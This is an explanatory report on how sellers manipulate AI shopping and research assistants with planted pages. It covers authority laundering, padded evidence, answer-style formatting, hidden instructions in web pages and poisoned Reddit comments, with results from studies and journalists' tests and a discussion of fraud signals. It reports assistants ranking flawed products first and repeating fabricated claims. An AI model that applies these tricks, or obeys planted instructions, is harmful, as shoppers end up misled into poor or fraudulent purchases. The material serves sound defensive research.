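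OpenAI's shopping research tool found about 20 candidate products per request, along with pages about them. Wen and colleagues renamed the products, which prevented models from relying on what they knew about the brands. They picked three weaker candidates per request to promote. By their labels, 97.4% of these failed at least one firm requirement.

In each test, a model read 22 documents and chose three products. Only one document changed, a short page from the seller of the flawed product. The truthful version stated the flaw. The 22 manipulated versions used one or more of seven tricks:

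- claiming that the product meets a requirement it doesn't meet
- leaving out the flaw
- adding praise that has little to do with the request
- making the seller's page look independent
- padding it with evidence that doesn't support the claim
- formatting it as a ready-made answer
- telling the model what to recommend

In one test, the shopper wanted a purifier with a true HEPA filter, enough capacity for the room and no ozone. One candidate had no proof of a true HEPA filter. When its page was truthful, the model Gemma 4 ranked it 15th and flagged the problem. When the page changed to a list of questions and answers that omitted the problem, Gemma ranked the purifier first, citing its $152 price and ozone-free operation. Wen and colleagues chose this example because it was a clear failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

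The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three with different versions of the seller's page.

| Seller's page | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) | Devstral Small 2 (24B) | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 3% | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| Instruction to the model only | 19% | 22% | 83% | 42% |
| False independence only | 47% | 49% | 83% | 54% |
| Padded evidence only | 52% | 49% | 78% | 67% |
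| Answer-style formatting only | 63% | 73% | 86% | 71% |
| Padded evidence and formatting | 81% | 79% | 90% | 79% |
| The same, plus false independence | 81% | 78% | 93% | 78% |
| Padded evidence and formatting, with the flaw left out | 84% | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| All seven tricks | 80% | 76% | 96% | 63% |

The largest increase was 83.2 percentage points, from 12.7% to 95.9%, for Devstral when the page used all seven tricks, including an instruction to rank the product first. Gemma's rate rose by 80.6 points without any instruction, when the page padded its evidence, left out the flaw and looked like an answer.

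Across the eight versions designed to resemble real sales pages, flawed air purifiers reached the top three in an average of 63% of tests for Gemma, 65% for Qwen and 83% for Devstral. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a study of persuasive text in product listings, found that products reached the top three in 57% of 1,152 attacks, compared with 17% of queries without an attack.

The flawed product usually didn't push the best one off the list. For Gemma, the share of answers with at least one of the best products in the top three fell only from 71% to 68%, but the share whose first recommendation failed a firm requirement rose from 17% to 76%. A shopper who buys the first recommendation would therefore often get the wrong purifier, even though a good one is often among the other suggestions.

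The product labels are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.5 labeled which products met which requirements, and two people who checked a sample agreed with 75% and 79% of its labels. They agreed with each other about as often. Most disagreements arose where the evidence was thin, so some of the "flawed" products may only be unproven. This uncertainty affects the size of the increases less, because each increase compares results for the same product with a truthful page and with a manipulated one.

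### False independence and padded evidence

Two of the tricks imitate the independence and evidence that make agreement between sources informative. False independence, which Wen and colleagues call "authority laundering", presents the seller's page as someone else's work, such as an independent buyer's guide. Padded evidence adds ratings, benchmarks or expert-sounding language that doesn't support the claim. For example, a purifier page might include "benchmark results" with no indication of whether anyone had tested the filter.

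Each trick worked by itself, but adding false independence to a page that already had padded evidence and answer-style formatting changed the rates by only −1.3 to +2.8 points. The models may have given little weight to who was behind such a page, or the other two tricks may have left little room for a further increase.

Pages with only these tricks should still state the flaw, because Wen and colleagues allowed the line stating it to change only when a version made a false claim or left the flaw out. If so, the models recommended products even though the seller's own page gave a reason not to. In a closer look at Gemma's answers, the flawed product reached the top three 93% of the time when Gemma missed the flaw, and still did so 59% of the time when Gemma recognised it.

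Noticing who wrote the page could be just as ineffective if the model didn't change its recommendation accordingly. In a test about office chairs, Gemma labelled one page as controlled by the seller but still relied on it to rank that seller's chair first, even though the chair was over budget.

These percentages can depend heavily on the exact wording. Wen and colleagues used all seven tricks in two kinds of page, a controlled combination and a more natural sales page. Gemma put the flawed product in the top three in 30% of tests with the controlled page and 80% with the sales page. DeepSeek did so in about 63% of tests with either page. The table is therefore a better guide to which pages can mislead a model than to how much each trick contributes.

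### From instructions to ordinary persuasion

Earlier research relied mainly on text that gave the model instructions. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, put invented products on their own website and asked two live assistants, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to recommend some of them. One camera page contained an instruction to mention only that camera, written in tiny white text that human readers could not see. When an invented camera competed with real ones from makers such as Nikon, hidden instructions like this raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

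In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) took real manufacturers' pages and added text written to manipulate the model. The added text moved low-ranked products up the list and also worked on Perplexity's models. They had also swapped product names between pages to test whether a model's ranking depended on the name, the text or the page's position, and models differed widely in which mattered most. FORGE uses a similar swap, but with an invented name and no instructions.

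Instructions planted in web pages seem to have become less effective. In SafeGEO, an instruction by itself was the weakest of the seven tricks for every model except Devstral. The test prompt told models to ignore instructions inside documents, which must have helped them resist, but an assistant's operator can do the same. A purifier seller in 2026 has more to gain from a page that looks like a helpful answer than from a planted instruction.

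### What the two tests leave out

FORGE and SafeGEO report different effects of page position. In FORGE, one planted page had almost no effect unless it was at the top. In SafeGEO, DeepSeek put the flawed product in its top three 76% of the time when the manipulated page came first and 58% of the time when it came last. The difference probably comes from the task. SafeGEO gives the model a full list of candidates to rank, so information about each product is useful. In FORGE, a model can find five good products before it reaches the seventh page.

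Each design also makes the seller's job easier in some ways and harder in others. FORGE gives the seller three high-ranking pages with text by real reviewers, so the details sound authentic. SafeGEO gives the seller only one page among 22 and leaves the others truthful, so it doesn't test fake consensus, though its results suggest that a seller may not always need fake consensus. But its models had no prior knowledge of any product, whereas in real life a well-known rival would have an advantage.

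Both tests require the model to fill a list, so it has to recommend something. An assistant that could run another search might look for the purifier's filter certificate or find out that the Lange company doesn't exist. None of the simple defences the two teams tried solved the problem without also discarding many good recommendations.

Only one seller manipulates pages in each test, while in a real market several might. Nestaas and colleagues tested that situation with four competing products. Each seller did better by manipulating pages, whatever the others did, but all of them got fewer recommendations when everyone did it. One of the models, Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks at once.

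Neither study tests a full campaign against a live search engine, in which a seller would have to publish pages, get them into the results and keep them there. Even Nestaas and colleagues, who used live assistants, mostly told them to search only the researchers' own website. Having to get pages into the results could change how much the number of pages matters. In FORGE, the fooled rate rose with the number of planted pages, but every planted page reached the model. Tang and colleagues put questions to eight live assistants and found that how often the answers named a client of the paid network depended on the product category and was unrelated to how many articles the client had published in the previous year. If search engines show an assistant only a few of a seller's articles, publishing hundreds more may make little difference.

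## Reports and audits of deployed assistants

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), used its annual consumer-rights gala to show planted web pages influencing public assistants. The gala featured a nonexistent fitness tracker called the Apollo-9. A system named Liqing automatically published large numbers of expert reviews, industry rankings and customer comments about the tracker, according to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, which cites a South China Morning Post report. Two chatbots then put it among their top choices for a smart health bracelet.

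This test comes closer to fake consensus than the other published tests on public assistants, because it combined fake expert, ranking and customer pages. The Apollo-9 also had real competition, since well-known companies make smart health bracelets and the question was simply "Recommend smart health bracelets", according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*.

But the Apollo-9 was a demonstration, and no seller was involved. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider ran the test at CCTV's request. The broadcast didn't name the chatbots, so nobody can repeat the test on them, and two answers are too few to estimate a success rate.

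### The people who sell recommendations

The broadcast also drew attention to a trade already operating openly. China Media Project reports that vendors offer GEO services on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. That guarantee is a sales claim, and it fits poorly with Tang and colleagues' finding that clients who published more articles weren't named more often.

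The founder of one such company said that businesses all hope their rivals won't poison AI systems "even as they themselves do it". Nestaas and colleagues found that competing sellers in their test faced the same dilemma.

Evan Bailyn, who runs the American agency First Page Sage, described a similar service in a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by PPC Land (2026). The agency places a "brand authority statement" about a client on at least ten websites, which typically belong to its other clients. If several company blogs call a hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica", that can be enough to make it ChatGPT's first answer about hot tubs for sciatica. The praise appears to come from separate companies, although one agency arranged it.

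Bailyn sells this service, so his account of its success is partly advertising, but his account of a failure is more believable. One client wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, but major news organisations had already reported where the client came from, and Bailyn admitted that the agency couldn't overcome that coverage. His method seems to work best for obscure products that few independent writers have covered. FORGE also found in laboratory tests that assistants were easiest to fool about such products.

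### A forum that stopped taking posts

In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, a class of compounds that companies often sell on the grey market. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes them as saying that companies were using the forum for "AEO", or answer engine optimization, another name for GEO. They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and heavy AI use, so the ban doesn't show how much of the problem came from sellers.

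404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an example from one of the moderators. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about high cholesterol. After comments had come in, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator, who eventually deleted the thread, believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. If that's right, an assistant that read the thread would have found what looked like an ordinary medical discussion with one helpful link.

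The moderators' reports are good evidence that companies try to plant posts, but not that the posts worked, because 404 Media didn't test whether any assistant recommended the app. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the case in its database of AI incidents. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* labels it as realised harm, but the explanation, which an AI system wrote, refers to harm to the forum and not to anyone who bought a product. The ban also stops honest users from starting threads about their own experience with peptides, which assistants could otherwise have learned from.

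### One page and nothing to contradict it

Journalists and marketers have tested assistants more directly by planting claims and asking about them. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that cited an invented contest in South Dakota and declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

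Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anybody searches for this subject, which made it easy to dominate. The assistants had only one source, Germain's page. A careful person who looked up the question would have found the same page, but would probably have noticed that Germain had written it and named himself champion. The assistants' failure to mention this is a real fault, but they didn't reject better evidence in favour of his page.

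In summer 2026, the marketer Deana Burke ran a test with an invented product, a natural deodorant for sensitive skin called Morrowen. She built a three-page website on an $11.25 domain, published one essay on the blogging platform Substack, and wrote no fake reviews. After about three weeks, Morrowen began to appear in AI answers. After a month, ChatGPT with web search on listed it first in all four answers to two narrow questions. In one of them, it was directly above a real brand backed by clinical tests. The most detailed account of the test comes from Dataiads, a company that sells services for online retailers' product listings.

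With search off, ChatGPT never named Morrowen, so the recommendations came from the planted pages and not from anything the model had learned in training. Claude and Gemini didn't name it at all. (MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) says that "other LLMs" recommended it too, but the Dataiads account gives separate results for each assistant and is probably more reliable.)

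Burke also asked 13 broad questions, such as which natural deodorant is best. The established brand Native kept its position on these and came first in 99 of 180 answers. The same invented product had done well on questions nobody else had answered, but it made little headway on these broad ones, which many people had. A purifier seller could take advantage of this difference by writing for "best purifier for a nursery with a parrot" instead of "best purifier".

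A result of four out of four is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 40%. All four answers may also have come from one account, and an assistant's answers can depend on the user's history.

### When the planted stories disagreed

In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) gave assistants conflicting sources. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells software for monitoring what assistants say about brands, and the article recommends that software.

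The test began with a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights. Before any false stories about the company were planted, eight assistants answered 56 leading questions, such as which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights, when none had. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the questions properly. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

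Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ to the Xarumei site, denying rumours, and planted three false stories elsewhere: a glossy blog post, a Reddit post by a supposed insider, and an article on the self-publishing site Medium that posed as an investigation. The Medium article corrected obvious lies circulating about the company, then added new ones, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland.

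The Medium article was the most persuasive. Answers from Gemini and Google's AI Mode had often cast doubt on Xarumei's existence, but now repeated the Portland story as fact. Perplexity, Grok and Microsoft Copilot also relied on the article. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37–39% of their answers. The two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7% of their answers and cited the official page in 84%.

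According to Makosiewicz, assistants that had to choose between a vague truth and a detailed fiction chose the fiction "almost every time". The published rates are much lower, though some of the 56 questions may not have forced that choice.

The scoring also assumes that an assistant should believe a company's own website over an outside investigation. That was right for Xarumei only because Makosiewicz had invented both the company and the investigation. Sellers could easily fool an assistant that always sided with them. If a real journalist found that a purifier leaked ozone, the maker could deny it on its website and the assistant would believe the denial. A fairer complaint is that the assistants presented the Medium article's claims as settled when the sources plainly disagreed.

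The three planted stories contradicted each other, so this wasn't a test of fake consensus either. The results show how assistants choose among conflicting accounts of an unknown company, and that debunking one lie can make the next one more convincing.

| Invented subject | What the tester planted | Assistants that repeated it | Assistants that rarely or never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog champion | One page on a personal website | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews | Claude |
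| Morrowen deodorant | A three-page website and one essay | ChatGPT with search on | Claude, Gemini |
| Xarumei paperweights | A blog post, a Reddit post and a Medium article | Gemini, Google AI Mode, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot | ChatGPT, Claude |

### Did Claude resist, or did it not look?

Claude repeated none of the planted claims in the table. But in the Xarumei test it also ignored the official website and kept answering that the brand didn't exist. Makosiewicz concluded that it couldn't see any of the pages. An assistant that never retrieves a planted page can't be misled by it, but it will also miss an honest new company. The hot-dog and deodorant tests also don't show whether Claude rejected the planted claims or never retrieved them.

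A test by the marketing agency Fractl avoided this problem by giving every model the same simulated search results, in which one invented company appeared beside five real ones. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94–100% of runs. Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently said it couldn't verify the company and explained why it was leaving the company out.

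That is better evidence of judgement than not mentioning a page the model may never have read. But like FORGE, the test didn't include an equally obscure real company for comparison, and it didn't use a live assistant.

Fractl also examined 11,573 AI answers across 15 industries and found that 85% of recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. Assistants evidently recommend smaller companies, which helps both honest newcomers and sellers who plant pages.

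### A sentence added to a busy page

A seller who doesn't want to build a website can add a comment to a page that assistants already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how well this might work on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations.

Searches on one topic often led back to the same pages, so running many searches may not protect the user by bringing in a wide range of sources. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics to three research agents whose code is public. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for more than one question. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different questions comparing products.

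For the main test, the researchers found the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often on each topic. They then ran the questions again while software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words praising an invented business to that page's short summary. They posted nothing on the real web. In one example, adding a sentence about an invented Mexican restaurant to the summary of a Reddit thread about food in Austin led an agent to call the restaurant "highly recommended".

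The chance that a report names the invented business is the chance that the agent retrieves the altered page, multiplied by the chance that it names the business once it has done so:

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

| Research agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the business after retrieving it | Named the business, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
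| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The agents named the business in 22–37% of all the reports. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38–51%, for reports that cited the planted text, but that range includes only reports for which the agent retrieved the altered page.

Even those rates may be higher than a real seller would achieve. The added sentence always appeared in the search summary, but a real search engine might summarise a different part of the thread, and a moderator might delete the comment first. In a version where the added text was not guaranteed to appear in the summary, Zhang and colleagues put about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads and altered three pages per topic. The agents still named the invented business in 18–31% of all reports. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is old by late-2026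 standards, so a stronger model might do better.

The topic made a large difference. After retrieving the altered page, Co-STORM named an invented brunch restaurant in 89% of reports, but an invented product in only 14% of reports comparing products. FORGE also found restaurants easier to fake than electronics. But some of the Co-STORM questions compared two named vacuum cleaners, so a third brand would be irrelevant regardless of the model's knowledge. Each topic also had only a few relevant reports.

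Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall rates to 33–46%. For STORM and OmniThink, most of the gain came from retrieving an altered page more often. Co-STORM was the only system that gained mostly by naming the business more often after retrieval. A seller who plants several comments may therefore benefit more from the higher chance that an assistant finds one of them than from the appearance of agreement.

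Zhang and colleagues also tested 460 questions about supplements with little good evidence behind them. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a compound that doesn't exist. The rate was lower mainly because the questions were more varied, so the agent retrieved the altered page only 21.5% of the time.

The researchers didn't attack commercial products, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the real web. Instead, they counted the sources that two of these products cited for the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. Google's product therefore seems more exposed to false claims planted on such pages, although OpenAI's may read them without citing them.

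Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. The preprint doesn't compare the two, and the models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred the government source until the social media claim was repeated. Zhang's worry is reasonable even if the statement is too strong.

### Fake shops are a different failure

Several audits have examined whether assistants send shoppers to fraudulent websites. Podqi, which sells brand protection and so gains from showing that brands need it, ran the largest. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

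These figures include answers that warned the shopper about the site. Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it. Since about 9% of all 6,795 answers contained such a site, roughly one answer in twenty recommended one. ChatGPT warned shoppers most often, in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site.

Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, adds that Podqi counted abandoned web addresses as risky because a fraudster could take them over later, so some of the "risky" sites were not yet dangerous. Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky sites 16% of the time, and the assistants sometimes invented regional shops for a brand. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so the ranking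 of the three assistants could also change quickly.

An assistant that recommends an impostor shop gives the wrong address for a brand the shopper has already chosen. The brand can confirm which address is its own. With fake consensus, the shop may be genuine and deliver exactly the purifier the shopper ordered, but the praise that led to the order came from the seller. No official list can establish whether thirty reviewers formed their opinions independently.

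The causes differ too. An assistant can make up a wrong address and send a shopper there even if nobody has planted a page. In 2025 the security company Netcraft mostly found made-up addresses that nobody was using. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that by June 2026, nearly 3,000 questions to four assistants had turned up links to live sites that attackers controlled.

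The scam-checking service Ask Silver found one such fraud in ChatGPT's shopping results. According to TechSpot, the links led to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The fake sites took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details.

### What the companies replied

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence campaigns. After Ask Silver's report, the company said it had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, according to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers*. Removal works for a copied shop that someone has reported, but thirty planted articles about a purifier may show no sign of manipulation when each is read alone.

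Google told the same newspaper that its AI features rely on ranking systems it has spent years improving to counter tricks such as keyword stuffing (filling a page with search terms). It added that Gemini uses filters to prevent large-scale manipulation. About a month later, news outlets were reporting that both Gemini and AI Overviews had repeated claims from Germain's hot-dog page. That page was a single readable article, so neither defence would necessarily have caught it.

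After the Podqi audit, Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting fake accounts and coordinated manipulation, and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove there is a human behind them. It also warned that planting posts for chatbots can backfire when users notice. The human check could make bots more expensive, but it won't stop a company from paying people to post. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can't forbid people to recommend a restaurant, and that a planted recommendation may look the same as a real one.

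None of these replies gives the share of planted pages that the company catches, or how often one still reaches an answer.

### How common it is, and what it costs shoppers

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often planted pages change the product advice that ordinary people receive. The tests above don't provide one, because the testers chose the subjects and often the exact questions. They may also overstate the problem, because a reporter is unlikely to publish a story about an invented contest that fooled no assistant.

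Estimates of spending on GEO can't fill the gap. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate that China's GEO market reached 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, and a forecast of $13.6 billion for 2026. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites another firm's forecast that the GEO market will reach only $7.3 billion by 2031. The two firms must be counting very different things, and both totals may include honest work.

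There is even less evidence of harm to buyers. Ask Silver's account shows how customers lose money to a copied shop, but Podqi's audit has no data on how many people followed the links or lost money. Losses from planted praise are harder to see, because someone who buys a mediocre purifier on an assistant's advice may never learn that a better one existed, or may blame the manufacturer. Many shoppers also get a recommendation from an assistant and then buy on Amazon, so the sale leaves no record of the advice.

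The Amazon studies could at least track ratings and complaints after sellers stopped buying reviews. A similar study of assistants could repeat real shoppers' questions every month and record which products each assistant recommended and who wrote or paid for the pages it cited. Independent laboratory tests would then show whether shoppers got worse purifiers when the praise came from the seller.

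## Which fraud signals an assistant can see, and who holds the rest

JD.com can check whether several purifier reviews came from one phone. An assistant that retrieves those reviews gets the text, perhaps with dates and usernames, but no information about the phone. Many of the best detectors depend on this kind of platform data, so their accuracy on a review platform is a poor guide to how well an assistant could spot fakes among the same reviews.

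In the table, "changed form" means that an assistant, or the search engine behind it, can build a cruder version of the signal from public pages.

| Signal | Who has the data | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Anyone who can read the page | Directly | The text is all there, but a competent fake gives little away |
| Near-duplicates | The assistant for the pages it retrieves, the search engine for the whole web | Directly | Copies are easy to match, but rewritten ones force the assistant to compare claims |
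| Posting times | The platform has exact times, and the search engine has the date it first found a page | In changed form | Publishers can alter the dates they display, and ten pages are too few to reveal a burst |
| Account history | The platform, with part of it on public profiles | In changed form | The assistant has to open each profile, and some sites have none |
| Purchase records | The marketplace | No | Outsiders see only a "Verified Purchase" label, and forums have no purchases to record |
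| Device and payment links | The platform and payment companies | No | These records are private |
| Reviewer–product graph | The platform, and partly anyone who can copy its public pages | In changed form | A search engine could link authors and sites to the brands they praise |
| Site ownership and links | Search engines and domain registrars | In changed form | Websites take the place of reviewer accounts |

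Amazon says its fraud models analyse data including an account's relations to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history. Outsiders can see only the public part of the review history. Amazon has good reason not to publish the rest, because sign-in records would expose honest customers and show sellers what to change to avoid detection.

The reviewer–product graph is the most promising signal to rebuild from outside, since Overgoor and colleagues identified most of the reviewers known to have been recruited using only public traces. But this takes a large collection of reviews, and an assistant answering one question may read only ten pages. Its operator would have to do the analysis in advance and store the results where the assistant could look them up.

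### Eight pages about one purifier

Suppose a shopper asks about an unfamiliar air purifier, and the assistant retrieves eight pages that praise it: three forum threads, two blogs, two "best of" lists and the maker's site. The maker's site isn't an independent opinion, but the assistant can compare the other pages with it. If both lists and one blog give the same noise level and room size as the maker, they probably copied its figures, so the four pages contain at most one measurement.

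The assistant can then look for signs that a reviewer has used the purifier. An owner might mention the price of a replacement filter, or which fan speed is too loud for sleeping. A blogger who describes a year of daily use is wrong or lying if the purifier went on sale four months ago.

Another search might turn up complaints, a laboratory test, or the purifier's entry in an industry directory of certified models. Certification is voluntary, so a missing entry proves nothing by itself. But if one of the lists calls the purifier certified and the directory has no record of it, the assistant should not repeat that claim.

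A search engine can add the sites' history. It may have first found both blogs and one of the lists within the same fortnight. The three sites may link to each other, or all have praised the same mattress and the same vitamin brand a month earlier, which would suggest an agency with several clients. Each clue has an innocent explanation. A product launch makes bloggers write in the same week, and thousands of unrelated sites can share one hosting company. A launch could also explain both why the pages were published together and why they link to the same shop, so an assistant that treats these as two separate signs of fraud could be counting the launch twice.

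Some of this evidence is available without a search index. Public registration records usually give a domain's registration date, though privacy services often hide the owner's name. The site for Morrowen, the invented deodorant, would have looked new, but so would the site of an honest start-up. A seller who wants an older-looking site can also buy an expired domain.

Only the forum's staff can find out whether the people asking and answering in the three threads used the same device, whether the accounts that upvoted the answers had ever done anything else, and what a moderator deleted before the assistant read the threads. But the staff have no proof that anyone bought the purifier. The shop has records of any orders the posters placed, and a payment company has records of any refunds the maker sent them.

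The earlier example, in which honest reviewers praise a good purifier 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, gives a rough idea of how much the forum's records matter. Assume again a 10% chance that one campaign is behind everything. The seven favourable pages other than the maker's site then multiply the odds that the purifier is good by only 1.7. Evidence from the forum's records could change that multiplier, although the assistant would read the same words on the pages either way. If the forum's staff found something ten times as likely under a campaign, such as one phone behind all three threads, the multiplier would fall to 1.07, and the pages would be almost no help in judging the purifier. If they found something ten times as likely without a campaign, such as posters with long and varied histories, it would rise to about 8.

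This assumes that either all the pages are planted or none are. But a maker could plant the blogs and lists for a purifier that three forum members honestly like, and clearing the forum accounts would then not show whether the other four pages are genuine.

### What a summary leaves out

An assistant can also leave out evidence that is on the page. *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a business rated 4.9 stars from 974 reviews on Trustpilot. The business had a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed another business. An answer that reported only "rated 4.9 by 974 customers" would be accurate but would omit the two most important facts.

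Many honest people write only one review, so the 91% should be compared with the share across Trustpilot. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that just over 23 million people wrote their first Trustpilot review in 2025. Trustpilot kept about 62 million of that year's reviews, so at most about 37% of them came from people who have only ever written one. The figures for the site and the business may come from different years, and a business that emails every customer for a review will attract more first-time reviewers than most. Even so, 91% is far above what is typical.

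Reading the text of reviews can help when the average rating misleads. Which? also found that two accounts had posted the same French review within two days of each other. In translation it read, "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!" A model that read this would be very unlikely to take it as a recommendation, but a star average counts whatever rating the accounts gave.

Planting fake content is also more effective when an assistant relies on a few pages instead of thousands of reviews. If a purifier has 2,000 reviews averaging 4.0 stars, eight fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.004. If an assistant retrieves ten pages and eight are planted, they make up 80% of its evidence. Getting a page to rank high enough to be retrieved is harder than posting a review, but the seller needs far fewer pages than reviews.

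Spreading a campaign over many websites hides it from detectors that look for dense groups of accounts. In the earlier example, 20 hired accounts that reviewed the same 5 purifiers on one site had a density of 4.0 links per node. If the seller instead uses 20 sites with one account on each, every site has 5 links among 6 nodes, a density of 0.83. That is lower than the ordinary customers' 1.4, so no site's own detector would find anything unusual.

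A search engine that collected the posts from all 20 sites and identified which purifier each one praised would recover the density of 4.0, even without knowing who owned the accounts. This works only because the seller promotes five products. With one purifier, the 20 accounts would form 20 links among 21 nodes, which looks like 20 strangers who each reviewed one product. The search engine might then have to rely on accounts that an agency reuses across clients. Tang and colleagues could map the paid network in China partly because its accounts published for many brands.

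Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* warns that when phony reviews appear on many sites, a model trained on the web may absorb their conclusions. The article doesn't measure how often this happens. If it does, the assistant has even less information for judging the claim than when it searches, because a belief learned in training comes without a page, an author or a date. The article also notes that a chat answer presents one conclusion, while a traditional results page lets the reader compare several.

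### What the platforms publish

Review platforms keep their evidence private but publish some of their conclusions. Trustpilot's conclusions matter to many assistants. Business Quarter reports that Seer Interactive, in a study for Trustpilot, examined 804,491 AI answers about 1,926 brands and found that they cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. Trustpilot has an interest in that result, but if it is right, many answers depend on how well one company removes fake reviews.

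NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) gives the main figures from Trustpilot's November report. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million of the 70 million reviews it received in 2025, or 11%, up 73% from 4.5 million removals in 2024. Software made 91% of the removals. The increase could come from more fakes, better detection or both. The published totals don't show how many fakes stayed up or how many honest reviews Trustpilot removed by mistake, so they can't be used to calculate recall or precision.

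In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity of its reviews and how well they represented customers' views. Trustpilot disputes the findings and has said it will appeal.

Yelp gives a fuller breakdown for 2025. Of about 22 million reviews, its software recommended about 70% and left 17% in the "not recommended" category. Staff removed 11%, and the reviews' writers removed 2%. These figures aren't estimates of fraud. Yelp says it improved its software to stop recommending reviews with too little detail, as well as reviews by people with undisclosed ties to a business. A short honest review can therefore end up in the same category as a paid one, which supports the earlier doubt about studies that treated the reviews Yelp filtered out as fake.

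The largest numbers in such reports can also reflect abuse other than review fraud. Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, mainly because of fake airline phone lines. It closed nearly 2,000 accounts for taking part in review exchange rings or similar activity.

Amazon publishes less. It blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, but its *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives only "hundreds of millions" for 2025, with no total for comparison. *How AI spots fake reviews* explains that Amazon screens reviews before publishing them, so an assistant reads only those that pass. Amazon's private data therefore gives the assistant some protection, though the remaining fakes are the ones that were hardest to catch.

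Public warnings are more useful to an assistant than annual totals because they apply to a particular business. In 2025 Yelp put 363 alerts on business pages after finding many suspicious positive reviews from one internet address, or reviews by users who might belong to a review-trading group. It put up another 128 after receiving evidence that someone had offered money or other incentives for reviews. Trustpilot had 10,338 active warnings. An assistant can't see the internet addresses, but it can read Yelp's conclusion in the alert.

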